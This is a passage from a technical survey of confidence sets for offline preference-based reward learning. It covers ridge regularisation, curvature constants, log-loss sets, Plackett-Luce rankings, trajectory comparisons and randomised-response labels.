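If λ stays fixed while n grows, A tends to zero but h(λ) tends to λB²/(μ + λ). Latham and Moharrami point out that this term does not vanish, and recommend a ridge of order 1/n, or none if Σ is invertible.

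A fixed λ can keep the bound on the loss high no matter how many comparisons are collected. In the ten-feature example, where every eigenvalue is 0.4 and the best policy is one unit from the reference, the ridge-free bound was about 1.6 at 10,000 comparisons. Fixing λ = 0.01 adds 4λB² = 0.04 to the squared radius, so the bound cannot fall below 2 × 0.2/√0.41 = 0.62. The ridge-free bound reaches 0.62 at about 63,000 comparisons and keeps falling.

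This floor appears only in the bound for the greedy policy, since λ doesn't affect that policy. The pessimistic policy's actual suboptimality can also have a floor, because an inflated penalty changes which policy the learner picks, as it did in the four-action example at λ = 1.

Only a ridge parameter λ of order 1/n works in both well-tested and null directions. Setting λ = A/B², which is of this order, keeps the n^(−1/2) rate of the loss bound in well-tested directions and holds the squared bound in a null direction, A/λ + B², at 2B². If λ shrinks like 1/√n, the bound in well-tested directions falls only like n^(−1/4). If λ shrinks like 1/n², the squared bound in a null direction grows in proportion to n.

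No λ makes the bound shrink in a null direction. If w has a component of length w₀ in the null space, the product of the radius and the coverage term is at least B·w₀ at every λ. Zhou and colleagues raise this as a problem for the choice v = 0, because with λ of order 1/n the coverage term can grow like √n and cancel the shrinking radius. This is another reason to subtract a reference policy's average features.

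### What the choice may depend on

The lemma behind the radius treats the pairs as fixed, so the analyst may use the eigenvalues of Σ to choose λ, as the effective-dimension rule does. The lemma's guarantee that the set contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ holds for each λ separately, and it may fail if the analyst uses the labels to choose λ. An analyst who builds sets for many values of λ and keeps the most convenient one may pick a λ for which the label errors happen to be large.

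When the pairs are fixed in advance, the ridge-free argument, which Latham and Moharrami also use, lets the analyst choose λ after looking at the labels. The only random event in the argument doesn't involve λ, so when that event occurs, the bound holds for every λ at once. The analyst may even use a different λ for each policy.

This freedom disappears when the random event depends on λ, as it does in the effective-dimension bound, where a larger λ reduces both the measured gradient and the limit on it. The analyst can instead list candidate values of λ beforehand and divide δ among them. Dividing δ = 0.05 among 20 candidates raises the log(1/δ) term from 3.0 to 6.0, which widens the statistical part of the radius by about 11 per cent at an effective dimension of 10.

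The choice of λ is more restricted when the pairs are gathered adaptively. The self-normalised inequality requires nλ to be fixed before the data arrive, so λ cannot depend even on the pairs. *Spectral bandits* (2026) restates the inequality with any fixed matrix Λ in place of a multiple of the identity, and replaces the norm bound with a limit on ‖θ*‖_Λ. This is useful when the analyst has reason to expect some weights to be smaller than others, since λI penalises all directions equally. But the analyst must also fix Λ in advance, because its determinant appears in the bound.

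### Replacing the sample matrix with its population version

The policy guarantee uses the matrix Σ of the pairs actually compared and requires no minimum λ. A minimum is needed when the analyst states coverage in terms of the policies that generated the pairs, for example to plan a dataset before collecting it. Coverage is then measured with Σ∞, the average of xxᵀ over all the pairs those policies could produce. By chance, Σ may be much smaller than Σ∞ in some direction.

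For instance, suppose that 0.05 per cent of possible pairs differ in humour by one unit. A sample of 10,000 pairs contains five of them on average, but contains none with probability 0.7 per cent. In that case, without a ridge, the population version, Σ∞, gives a count of 5 when the sample count is 0, and no constant factor relates the two. Adding a ridge with nλ = 2.5 changes the counts to 7.5 and 2.5, so the population version overstates the evidence by only a factor of 3.

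Zhou and colleagues take the general result from *Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation* (2021). If λ is at least of order (d/n)·log(n/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ

(1/3)(Σ∞ + λI) ≤ Σ + λI ≤ (5/3)(Σ∞ + λI)

in every direction. The proof applies Bernstein's inequality, a bound on sums of random variables with small variance, to one direction at a time. It then covers the unit ball with a fine grid of directions. The number of grid points is exponential in d, so its logarithm contributes the factor d. The factor log n comes from requiring the result for all sample sizes at once.

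For independent pairs, λ can be smaller. A lemma in *Implicit Regularization of Accelerated Methods in Hilbert Spaces* (2019) gives the same factor of 3 when λ is at least 8b²β/n, where b is the largest vector length, which is 2 for feature differences when L = 1, and β is a logarithm containing the effective dimension. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) likewise needs λ only of order log(d/δ)/n. *Beyond Least-Squares* (2019) has a similar condition for a class of losses that includes the logistic loss.

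The rule λ = A/B² usually satisfies these conditions. With L = 1, the factor 1/(γ²B²) is never below about 80, so λ is at least about 80(d + log(1/δ))/n. That exceeds (d/n)·log(n/δ) for any dataset anyone could collect, though the 2021 lemma has an unspecified constant. In the balanced ten-feature example with 10,000 comparisons, A/B² is 0.118, while the explicit condition from 2019 requires only about 0.03.

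An alternative to adding a ridge is to assume good coverage. Latham and Moharrami show that if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ∞ is s, then (32/s)·log(3d/δ) comparisons are enough to make the smallest eigenvalue of Σ at least s/2, with probability at least 1 − δ/3. With ten features, s can be at most 0.2 when both responses are independent draws from the reference policy. About 1,000 comparisons are enough at s = 0.2, and about 205,000 are enough at s = 0.001.

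### The relative condition number

The step from Σ to Σ∞ is what allows Zhou and colleagues to bound the coverage term by √(3dκ), where κ is the relative condition number. In matrix form, with Σ_target for the average of xxᵀ between the target and reference policies' responses, its definition is

κ = the maximum over all directions u of (uᵀΣ_target u) / (uᵀΣ∞u).

To bound the squared coverage term, the proof first replaces Σ with Σ∞, which multiplies the bound by 3, and then replaces Σ∞ with Σ_target, which multiplies it by κ. It then uses Jensen's inequality to move the average over responses outside the squared norm, which leaves the average of xᵀΣ_target⁻¹x. That average is the trace of the d × d identity matrix, which gives the factor d.

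The last two steps are wasteful, and the factor d is unnecessary. The vector w = φ̄(π) − v is the average of x under the target and reference policies. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so for every u

(uᵀw)² ≤ uᵀΣ_target u ≤ κ·uᵀΣ∞u.

This implies ‖w‖²_{(Σ∞+λI)⁻¹} ≤ κ, and the coverage term is at most √(3κ). For 768 features, the improvement is a factor of about 28.

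In the accuracy and humour example, Σ∞ could have 0.96 and 0.04 on its diagonal. Suppose that on 50 per cent of prompts the target policy is accurate and the reference is not, and that on a separate 40 per cent the target policy is funny and the reference is not. The ratios are 0.5/0.96 = 0.52 for accuracy and 0.4/0.04 = 10 for humour, so κ = 10. The bound of Zhou and colleagues is 7.7, and the version without d is 5.5. The coverage term, computed from Σ∞ without a ridge, is 2.1. Much of the gap between 5.5 and 2.1 comes from the factor of 3, which allows for sampling error.

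### When B and γ are unknown

The formula for λ depends on the norm bound B and the curvature constant γ, neither of which comes from the data. λ is also very sensitive to B, because γ shrinks exponentially as B grows. In the ten-feature example with 10,000 comparisons and L = 1, the prescribed λ is 0.13 at B = 0.5, 0.12 at B = 1, 1.04 at B = 2 and 24 at B = 3. No eigenvalue of Σ can exceed 4, so at B = 3 the regularisation outweighs the data in every direction.

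If B and γ are right, every λ gives a valid confidence set, and a λ ten times too large makes the squared bound at most 11 times the best possible. But if B is too small, the set may exclude θ* whatever λ is.

An experiment by Latham and Moharrami shows how far practice can be from the formula. They fitted reward parameters to about 74,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, using 768 features of unit length and an L2 penalty of 0.01 in the estimator. The larger of the two fitted parameter vectors had a length of about 116. They used this length as B to set their optimiser's step size, not to build a confidence set. With that value of B, the formula would give a λ of about 10¹⁹⁵. Even B = 1 gives λ = 0.95, and since the eigenvalues sum to at most 4, at most four of the 768 directions could have an eigenvalue above λ.

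Engineers usually choose the regularisation strength by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out labels. This selects the estimator's L2 penalty, which the theorem does not include. It cannot select λ, because λ does not affect the predictions.

The two can be connected. Suppose the estimator minimises the average loss plus (γλ/2)‖θ‖², still within the norm bound. Repeating the earlier comparison of the loss at θ̂ and θ* gives

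‖Δ‖_M ≤ (2/γ)·‖g‖_{M⁻¹} + 2√λ·B,

where g is again the gradient of the unpenalised loss at θ*. This has the same two parts as the lemma, one from label noise and one from the ridge. *Beyond Least-Squares* also analyses penalised estimators, with an effective dimension that depends on λ. For pairs fixed in advance, ‖g‖_{M⁻¹} is at most ‖g‖_{Σ†} for every λ, so one event covers all penalties, including one chosen by cross-validation. A simpler safeguard is to tune the penalty on a tenth of the comparisons and build the confidence set from the rest, which widens the statistical part of the radius by about 5 per cent.

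A ridge penalty correctly chosen by cross-validation may still be a bad one for choosing a policy. Held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training comparisons, so the held-out score mainly measures accuracy in the directions that annotators often compared and contains almost no information about the others. If humour differs in 4 of 100 pairs, its weight hardly affects the held-out score, but it may determine which response a new policy gives.

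The unknown B is harder to remove. Linear bandit algorithms commonly require the user to supply it, and *Empirical Bound Information-Directed Sampling for Norm-Agnostic Bandits* (2025) finds only a handful of papers that try to relax the requirement. One of them, *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022), lets the ridge change over time and uses a confidence width that doesn't contain B. This can work because the contribution of the unknown norm, λ‖θ*‖², eventually falls below the statistical term if λ shrinks fast enough. But the statistical term for comparisons, unlike the one for numerical rewards, also depends on B through γ, so shrinking λ removes only one of the two ways B affects the width.

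Szentpéteri and Csáji (2026), in *Distribution-Free Confidence Ellipsoids for Ridge Regression with PAC Bounds*, show explicitly how the ridge parameter affects the size of their ellipsoids, without assuming a noise scale. Their method requires noise that is symmetric about zero, but the noise in a preference label is symmetric only when the two responses are equally likely to be preferred.

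## The curvature constant and tighter confidence sets

The statistical term A contains the square of 1/γ, and 1/γ = 2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB) grows exponentially with the norm bound B. The table also lists σ(2LB), the highest win rate that each value of LB allows.

| LB | Highest win rate | 1/γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 57 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 405 | 164,000 |
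| 5 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

Allowing for 99.75 per cent agreement among annotators on some pair, instead of 88 per cent, therefore requires about 1,800 times as many comparisons for a given radius.

### Why near-certain choices carry little information

A reward gap of 5 gives the better response a win rate of 99.3 per cent, and a gap of 6 gives it 99.8 per cent. In 1,000 comparisons, the worse response wins about 7 times in the first case and 2 or 3 times in the second, so the two gaps are hard to tell apart. Gaps of 0 and 1 also differ by one unit, but they are easier to tell apart because the corresponding counts are about 500 and 269.

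With m comparisons of the same pair, the estimated gap has a variance of about 1/(m·σ′(z)), where z is the true gap and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 comparisons at a gap of 0 and about 600 at a gap of 5. *Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in logistic bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees a yes-or-no outcome. High-reward actions can be poor choices for learning because their outcomes are almost always the same.

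This explains one of the two factors of 1/γ in the lemma's squared radius. The other arises because the proof uses the largest possible label variance, ¼, to bound the gradient and the smallest possible slope to bound the curvature. For a logistic choice, the label's variance equals the slope, so a comparison with little curvature also has little noise. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about earlier bandit analyses, where at least one of the two bounds is loose because the two extremes never occur at the same place.

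### The four-action example again

In the example that separates greedy from pessimistic learning, the longest feature vector has length L = √2, and B = 2, so 2LB = 5.66 and 1/γ = 288. With d = 3, n = 500, δ = 0.05, C = 1 and a negligible λ, the radius is 288·√(6.0/500), or about 32. The largest true reward gap between any two actions is 1.1, and the norm bound allows no gap above 2.83.

Computing γ from only the compared pairs would remove most of this excess. The lemma uses the largest gap that any two responses could have, but the proof uses the slope only at the compared pairs. In the example, both of these pairs have feature differences of length 1. Their gaps are at most 2, so 1/γ is 9.5 and the radius is 1.04. With v = 0, pessimism then needs roughly 54,000 comparisons to rank action 4 above action 3, down from roughly 50 million.

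An engineer with the data can make this correction by replacing 2LB with B times the length of the longest feature difference in the data. If a few pairs have unusually long differences, the engineer can also discard them, since that decision doesn't depend on the labels. The correction doesn't help if ordinary pairs have long differences too.

### Weighting comparisons by label variance

Faury and colleagues remove the mismatch between variance and slope by replacing Σ with the Hessian ∇²f(θ) from the earlier proof, written H(θ) here. This matrix weights each xxᵀ by σ′(θᵀx), the variance of that comparison's label under θ. The weight is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.0066 for a pair with a gap of 5.

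Suppose that L = ½, so that feature differences have length at most 1, and write H for H(θ*). With nλ fixed in advance, Faury and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, at all sample sizes at once,

‖g‖_{(H+λI)⁻¹} ≤ √λ/2 + 2Q/(n√λ),

Q = ½·log(det(H + λI)/det(λI)) + log(1/δ) + d·log 2.

The bound holds for adaptive queries, and γ does not appear in it.

The self-normalised proof averages an exponential over vectors drawn from a normal distribution with covariance I/(nλ), where λ is the ridge parameter. When the exponent uses the true variance of each label instead of a worst-case value, the proof works only for vectors of length at most 1. Faury and colleagues therefore truncate the distribution at length 1, so λ now also has to be large enough that the truncation removes little. The bound is smallest at λ = 4Q/n, where it equals 2√(Q/n). If Q is 50, choosing λ = 1/n instead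 makes the bound about seven times as large. The recommended λ is thus of order (d·log n)/n, while the earlier analysis allowed a much smaller λ.

A later inequality of the same type, in *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025), has no explicit dependence on d, which makes it useful for features with thousands of coordinates. It is based on Freedman's inequality for sums of dependent variables.

Going from the gradient to the parameters requires a comparison of slopes at θ̂ and θ*. The logistic function satisfies |σ″| ≤ σ′, a property called generalised self-concordance, so its slope changes by at most a factor of e for each unit of reward gap. Faury and colleagues use this to show that

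‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{H+λI} ≤ (1 + 2B)·[√λ(B + ½) + 2Q/(n√λ)],

provided that θ̂ satisfies the norm bound. Their estimator has an L2 penalty with the same λ, so changing λ here changes the estimate as well as the matrix. The radius now grows polynomially in B instead of exponentially.

The policy argument works with any matrix, so H + λI can replace Σ + λI in both the radius and the coverage term. However, H depends on the unknown θ*, so the learner can't compute it. H is also never larger than Σ/4 and can be as small as γΣ, so the coverage term grows, in the worst case by a factor of 1/√γ. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) observe in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a factor of 1/√γ removed from the radius this way returns in the final guarantee. But it returns in full only if the comparisons that cover the target policy had nearly certain outcomes. With Σ, the bound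 is larger to allow for extreme gaps even if no compared pair has one.

### A Fisher-Bernstein radius for fixed pairs

In an appendix, Latham and Moharrami apply the same idea to pairs fixed in advance and then convert the result back to Σ, so that the learner can compute it. Let r be the rank of Σ, and let h be the largest value of √(xᵢᵀΣ†xᵢ) over the compared pairs, which is large if some comparison is the only one in its direction. For L = 1 and one set of labels, let q = r·log 5 + log(4/δ). (They treat two groups of annotators together, which makes their logarithm slightly larger.) With c = 4B/(1 − exp(−4B)), define

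b₁ = (1/γ)·√(2q/n),

b₂ = (c/√γ)·[2√(2q/n) + 4hq/(3n√γ)].

Then ‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_{Σ+λI} ≤ min(b₁², b₂²) + 4λB².

The bound b₁ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each label error, and b₂ comes from Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance. The Bernstein step uses the matrix H(θ*), known in statistics as the Fisher information. Self-concordance introduces the factor c, and converting from H back to Σ introduces 1/√γ. The ridge penalty affects the bound only through 4λB², so λ can be zero even if Σ has a null space.

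The leading part of b₂ has a factor of 1/√γ where b₁ has 1/γ. The remaining dependence on γ is in the last part of b₂, which is proportional to 1/γ but shrinks like 1/n. Latham and Moharrami point out that the improvement therefore matters only once n is large relative to h²q/γ.

The improvement also requires a large B. Even with unlimited data, b₂ is below b₁ only if 1/√γ exceeds 2c, which for L = 1 means B above about 3.3. At B = 1, b₂ is more than twice b₁. At B = 5, with ten features and perfectly balanced data, b₁ needs more than about 500 million comparisons to give a smaller radius than the norm bound alone. b₂ needs about a tenth as many, 47 million, which is still far more than any preference dataset contains.

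Their proof also contains a simpler improvement that helps at every B. The earlier derivation compared the values of the loss at θ̂ and θ*, which gave (γ/2)·‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −gᵀΔ. Latham and Moharrami compare the slopes instead. Because θ̂ minimises the loss over a convex set, moving from θ̂ towards θ* cannot reduce the loss to first order. This gives γ·‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −gᵀΔ, which halves the radius. In the example with ten features, 10,000 comparisons and L = B = 1, the radius falls from 0.49 to 0.25 if the earlier bound on the gradient is kept.

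Both b₁ and b₂ carry over to the offline policy guarantee without changing its proof, because the confidence set is still an ellipsoid around θ̂ in the norm of Σ + λI.

### Sets defined by the log-loss

A different approach avoids measuring distances in θ altogether. Let ℒ(θ) = n·f(θ) be the total loss on the data, and keep every allowed θ that fits almost as well as the best one:

{θ of length at most B : ℒ(θ) − ℒ(θ̂) ≤ W}.

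Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, prove that this set contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ, at all sample sizes at once and for adaptive queries, if

W = log(1/δ) + d·log(4eLBn/d)

and n is at least d/(4LB). There is no γ in W, and B appears only inside a logarithm.

A simplified version of the proof starts from the likelihood ratio exp(ℒ(θ*) − ℒ(θ)), which has an expected value of 1 for any fixed θ by the same label-by-label argument as in the self-normalised proof. Its average over the ball of radius B also has an expected value of 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ that average never reaches 1/δ.

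Now shrink the ball towards θ̂ by a factor t. The smaller ball has a share tᵈ of the volume, and every θ in it is within 2Bt of θ̂. Each comparison's loss changes by at most 2L per unit of distance, so these parameters fit worse than θ̂ by at most 4LBnt. The average ratio is then at least

tᵈ·exp(ℒ(θ*) − ℒ(θ̂) − 4LBnt).

Since this is below 1/δ, taking logarithms and setting t = d/(4LBn) gives the result.

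The log-loss argument uses a uniform distribution over the ball in place of the normal distribution in the self-normalised proof, so it needs no ridge, even for adaptive queries. This is consistent with the example of Chen, Qian and colleagues, in which ‖g‖_{Σ†} fails to shrink, because the log-loss argument uses the norm bound and does not bound ‖g‖_{Σ†}.

Two papers from 2026 prove that sets of this kind are valid for adaptive queries. Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues put an L2 penalty inside the loss, so λ changes both the estimate and the shape of the set. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, use no ridge penalty and allow nonlinear reward functions. Their cut-off is 5/2 plus 60(2S + 1) times a logarithm that measures the size of the reward class. S bounds the absolute reward, and at S = 1 the multiplier is 180. Lee, Yun and Jun have no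 such multiplier, so their set is much easier to use for linear rewards.

All three papers use the sets for online learning, but the offline policy argument needs only a set that contains θ* with high probability. A pessimistic learner can therefore use the worst reward in the log-loss set directly. Finding that reward requires minimising a linear function over a convex set. This takes more computation than the closed form for an ellipsoid, but the learner doesn't need to know γ.

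### Ellipsoids from the log-loss set

To state a coverage condition, one still has to relate the log-loss to a weighted norm. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use the smallest slope. By Taylor's theorem and the optimality of θ̂, (γn/2)·‖Δ‖²_Σ is at most ℒ(θ*) − ℒ(θ̂), which gives

‖Δ‖²_{Σ+λI} ≤ 2W/(γn) + 4λB².

Their Lemma A.1 has W/(γn) because the proof drops the factor of ½ in the Taylor remainder. Even with the factor restored, the squared radius contains 1/γ instead of 1/γ². Unlike the Fisher-Bernstein radius, this radius has no remainder term and requires no minimum sample size beyond the condition for W. The drawback is the factor of log n in W.

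Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep a ridge, but the step from the log-loss set doesn't need one. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, restate the lemma with the unregularised matrix and no ridge contribution, and also omit the factor of 2. They use the lemma to learn the costs of participants, such as electricity consumers, from the participants' choices between allocations. Their queries are fixed in advance and span the feature space, so the matrix is invertible. The underlying result also covers adaptive queries.

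The smaller radius also gives a more sensible ridge parameter. In the ten-feature example with B = 3, the rule λ = A/B² gave 24, which is larger than any possible eigenvalue. With ρ₀² = 2W/(γn), the rule λ = ρ₀²/(4B²) gives 0.24.

Lee, Yun and Jun use self-concordance instead of the smallest slope, and obtain an ellipsoid in the Hessian at the estimate:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_{H(θ̂)+λI} ≤ 2(1 + 2LB)·(W/n + 4λB²).

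This holds for any λ ≥ 0 and for adaptive queries. The learner can compute H(θ̂), which removes the main obstacle to using a variance-weighted matrix offline. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prefer the unweighted matrix because a learner that keeps adding comparisons can update it and its inverse with little computation, while the Hessian changes whenever θ̂ does. This advantage hardly matters with a fixed dataset, because the learner computes the matrix only once.

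The next table gives radii for ten features, 10,000 comparisons, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, when every eigenvalue of Σ is 0.4. Each radius bounds the Σ-weighted error when λ is negligible. The Hessian row is for the case where the estimated gaps of the compared pairs are close to 0, which makes H(θ̂) about Σ/4.

| Source of the radius | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 | B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope comparison with 1/γ, fixed pairs | 0.25 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 570 |
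| Log-loss with smallest slope | 0.43 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 22 |
| Log-loss with Hessian at θ̂ | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Norm bound alone | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |

At B = 1 the simple fixed-pair bound is the best, because γ loosens a bound only slightly there and the logarithm in W loosens it more. By B = 3 the fixed-pair bound is worse than the norm bound alone. The Hessian radius barely grows with B, so an engineer who is unsure of B can choose a generous value. This advantage shrinks if the compared pairs really are lopsided, since their weights in H(θ̂) are then small.

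### What remains of γ

Some bandit results seem to go further and remove γ from the leading term of the bound. Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2026), in *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits*, list the bounds on cumulative regret, the total loss over T rounds. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound was (d/γ)·√T in 2010. Faury and colleagues reduced it to d√T + d²/γ in 2020. Work from 2021 reduced it to d√(γ*T) + d²/γ, where γ* is the slope at the best action, so the leading term is smaller when the logistic curve is flat there.

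These bounds still depend on the constant γ, but in a different place. In the 2020 bound, the second part is smaller than the first only when T exceeds d²/γ². With ten features, that threshold is about 9,000 rounds if 1/γ is 9.5 and about 49 billion if 1/γ is 22,000.

The improvement in the leading part also depends on how these papers measure loss. A logistic bandit's loss is a difference in the probability of success. Mistaking a gap of 6 for a gap of 5 changes that probability by only 0.4 percentage points, so errors on the flat part of the curve add little to the loss. In offline RLHF, sub-optimality is a difference in reward, so the same mistake counts as a full unit.

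Ben Yahmed and colleagues measure loss in reward and still move 1/γ into a lower-order term. Their learner chooses its own pairs. As it improves, both responses in a pair get close to the best one, so the gap between their rewards approaches zero, where the sigmoid's slope is ¼. An offline learner cannot choose to collect such pairs.

A lower bound from Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues suggests that a factor of 1/√γ is sometimes unavoidable for offline data. They construct problems in which every available action lies on the same flat part of the curve, with slope about γ*. Once T exceeds a multiple of d²/γ*, no learner can estimate the rewards with error below about d/√(γ*T), even if it chooses every query adaptively. A flatter curve therefore makes the rewards harder to estimate. Their final rate of d·√(γ*/T) improves as the curve flattens because they measure loss in probability, which multiplies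 the reward error by γ*.

In the corresponding preference dataset, annotators compare every good response with the same very bad one. Suppose two responses have rewards of 5 and 6 relative to a baseline. Estimating the gap between them to a standard error of 0.5 takes about 2,200 comparisons of each with the baseline, but only about 20 comparisons with each other. Once the data are collected, no confidence set can make up for the less informative comparisons.

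Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues show the benefit of better-placed queries in a simulation. With 128 candidate actions, all on the flat part of the curve, their two algorithms, which seek out informative actions, needed several thousand rounds to bring the loss below 0.01. When they added 14 actions with much lower rewards but outcomes close to even, the algorithms needed a few hundred rounds in most runs.

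## Rankings, trajectories, noisy labels and inexact features

The confidence sets so far assume independent labels, each comparing one pair of responses with exactly known features. Preference datasets often violate these assumptions because annotators rank several responses at once or compare whole conversations, some labels are wrong, or the features may be estimates. Most steps of the earlier proof still work in these cases, but the radius can gain a term that more comparisons do not reduce, and then λ should not shrink to zero either.

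### Rankings of several responses

For InstructGPT, annotators ranked several responses to each prompt. The usual model for such rankings is Plackett-Luce, in which the annotator picks the best of K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the annotator ranks them in the right order with probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

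With n rankings, Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the nK(K − 1)/2 pairs they contain. Zhu and colleagues analyse two estimators for this setting. The full-ranking estimator maximises the Plackett-Luce probability of the complete rankings. The split estimator, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, breaks each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model to all of them.

Their bound is tighter for the split estimator, which has the same radius as before, with n now the number of rankings. The bound for the full-ranking estimator has an extra factor of K⁴ in the statistical term, and γ falls to exp(−4LB). With ten features, 10,000 rankings of four responses, L = B = 1, C = 1 and a negligible λ, the radius is 0.34 for the split estimator and 31 for the full-ranking one. The rule λ = A/B² sets λ to 0.12 for the split estimator and about 990 for the full-ranking one, although no eigenvalue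 of Σ can exceed 4.

Yet Zhu and colleagues also show that the full-ranking estimator has the smaller variance as n grows. The two results do not conflict, because the first compares upper limits on the errors and the second compares the errors themselves. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the K⁴ comes from a loose proof. The log-loss set of Lee, Yun and Jun supports this view. Its proof works for any likelihood, and the loss of one ranking changes by at most 2L(K − 1) per unit of distance in θ, so the cut-off becomes

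W = log(1/δ) + d·log(4eLB(K − 1)n/d).

Here K appears only inside a logarithm. In the example, moving from pairs to rankings of four raises W from 96 to 107.

The split bound is also loose, because a ranking of nine responses gives the same radius as a single comparison. Pairs from one ranking are not independent, because an annotator who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Under the Plackett-Luce model, each pair taken alone follows Bradley-Terry, so the label errors still average to zero. But in the worst case, all N = K(K − 1)/2 errors from a ranking of K responses move together. This multiplies the noise term R² by N, which cancels the gain from having N times as many pairs. Setting n to the number of pairs would shrink the radius by a factor of √N, or 6 for rankings of nine, which the proof does not justify.

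The true value of a ranking lies between these extremes. If all the rewards are equal, a full ranking gives the same asymptotic variance as 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) independent comparisons of randomly chosen responses, and a split ranking gives the same as 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) such comparisons.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Worth with the full ranking | Worth after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
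| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting loses about 6 per cent of the information at K = 4 and 12.5 per cent at K = 9, and the loss approaches 25 per cent for very long rankings.

Simulations by Zhu and colleagues show the same pattern. They drew the features and θ* from a three-dimensional normal distribution and used between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimators converged at K = 4 and K = 9, but the full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, by a wider margin at K = 9. But the simulated annotators followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly. Real annotators may order the best responses carefully and the rest carelessly, in which case the two estimators would converge to different weights.

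The split estimator therefore gives a pessimistic learner the more useful ellipsoid, with λ = A/B² and n equal to the number of rankings. A learner that uses the full ranking instead can use the log-loss set.

### Comparisons of whole trajectories

Annotators can also compare trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, by their total reward over H steps. The feature difference x is then the sum of φ over one trajectory minus the sum over the other. Its length can reach 2HL, so the largest possible eigenvalue of Σ is H² times what it was. The reward gap can reach 2HLB, which gives

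γ = 1 / (2 + exp(2HLB) + exp(−2HLB)).

With L = B = 1, 1/γ is 9.5 for one step, 22,000 for five steps and 485 million for ten. (The lemma as printed by Zhu and colleagues omits exp(2HLB), which would keep γ at 1/3 or more at every horizon. That is impossible, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4.)

This growth comes from letting the total reward increase with the number of steps. If the total stays within a fixed range, so that B shrinks like 1/H, then γ and A do not change. The rule λ = A/B² then makes λ grow like H², at the same rate as the largest possible eigenvalue.

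A pessimistic learner also needs the average summed features of every candidate policy, which depend on how actions affect the state. Zhu and colleagues assume the learner knows the transition probabilities. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, drop this assumption and measure how much harder learning becomes when only whole trajectories are labelled.

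They begin with one numerical score per trajectory. The score's expected value is the trajectory's total reward, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. Their algorithm finds the reward and value functions least favourable to the current policy, with a penalty for fitting the scores badly or for inconsistency between successive steps. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values, and repeats. The penalty replaces a confidence set, so the method has no Σ or λ. Let C_sa be the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of the best policy's probability of a state and action to the data policy's. Ignoring logarithms and approximation errors, the loss is at most of order H²√(C_sa/n).

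Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on the factor H², using hard cases with two actions at each step and nothing to learn about transitions. The rough argument is that a score between 0 and H can have noise of order H, so a learner with n trajectories can estimate the gap between the two actions at any one step only to within about H/√n. Mistakes of that size at all H steps add up to H²/√n, so the number of trajectories needed for a given loss grows like H⁴. For learners that observe a reward at every step, Ren and Xie quote a lower bound of order H³.

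For preferences between trajectories, replacing the squared error with the logistic loss gives the same leading rate, multiplied by constants that depend on the comparison model. The analysis treats that model as fixed. But the constants must cover total rewards between 0 and H, and the standard Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of only about e⁻ᴴ when two trajectories' total rewards differ by H. The number of comparisons needed may therefore still grow exponentially with H.

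Zhan and colleagues showed that coverage of each step is not enough in general. It is enough for Ren and Xie because they also assume that both trajectories come from one policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. Suppose a task has two steps, each with actions a and b, and the dataset contains only the sequences ab and ba. Both actions occur at both steps, but the comparisons do not determine how aa compares with either sequence. If the data policy chose independently at each step, aa and bb would occur as well, and the comparisons would separate the effects of the two steps.

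The additive reward matters just as much. Ren and Xie also consider trajectories that succeed only if every step succeeds, just as a proof is correct only if every line is correct. Each step has one right action, which the learner does not know. Even with deterministic transitions and C_sa at most 2, the number of scored trajectories needed for a useful policy grows like 2ᴴ. At H = 20, an expected loss below 1/8 requires more than 260,000 of them. Preferences should be no better here, because both trajectories in nearly every pair would fail.

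### Private and corrupted labels

An annotator's preferences can be sensitive, for instance if they concern money or politics. Randomised response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects them by having the annotator report the true label with probability σ(ε) = eᵋ/(1 + eᵋ) and the opposite label otherwise. The privacy budget ε, which is unrelated to the label errors εᵢ, limits what a report can reveal, because either report is at most eᵋ times as likely under one true label as under the other. At ε = 1, 73 per cent of reports are true.

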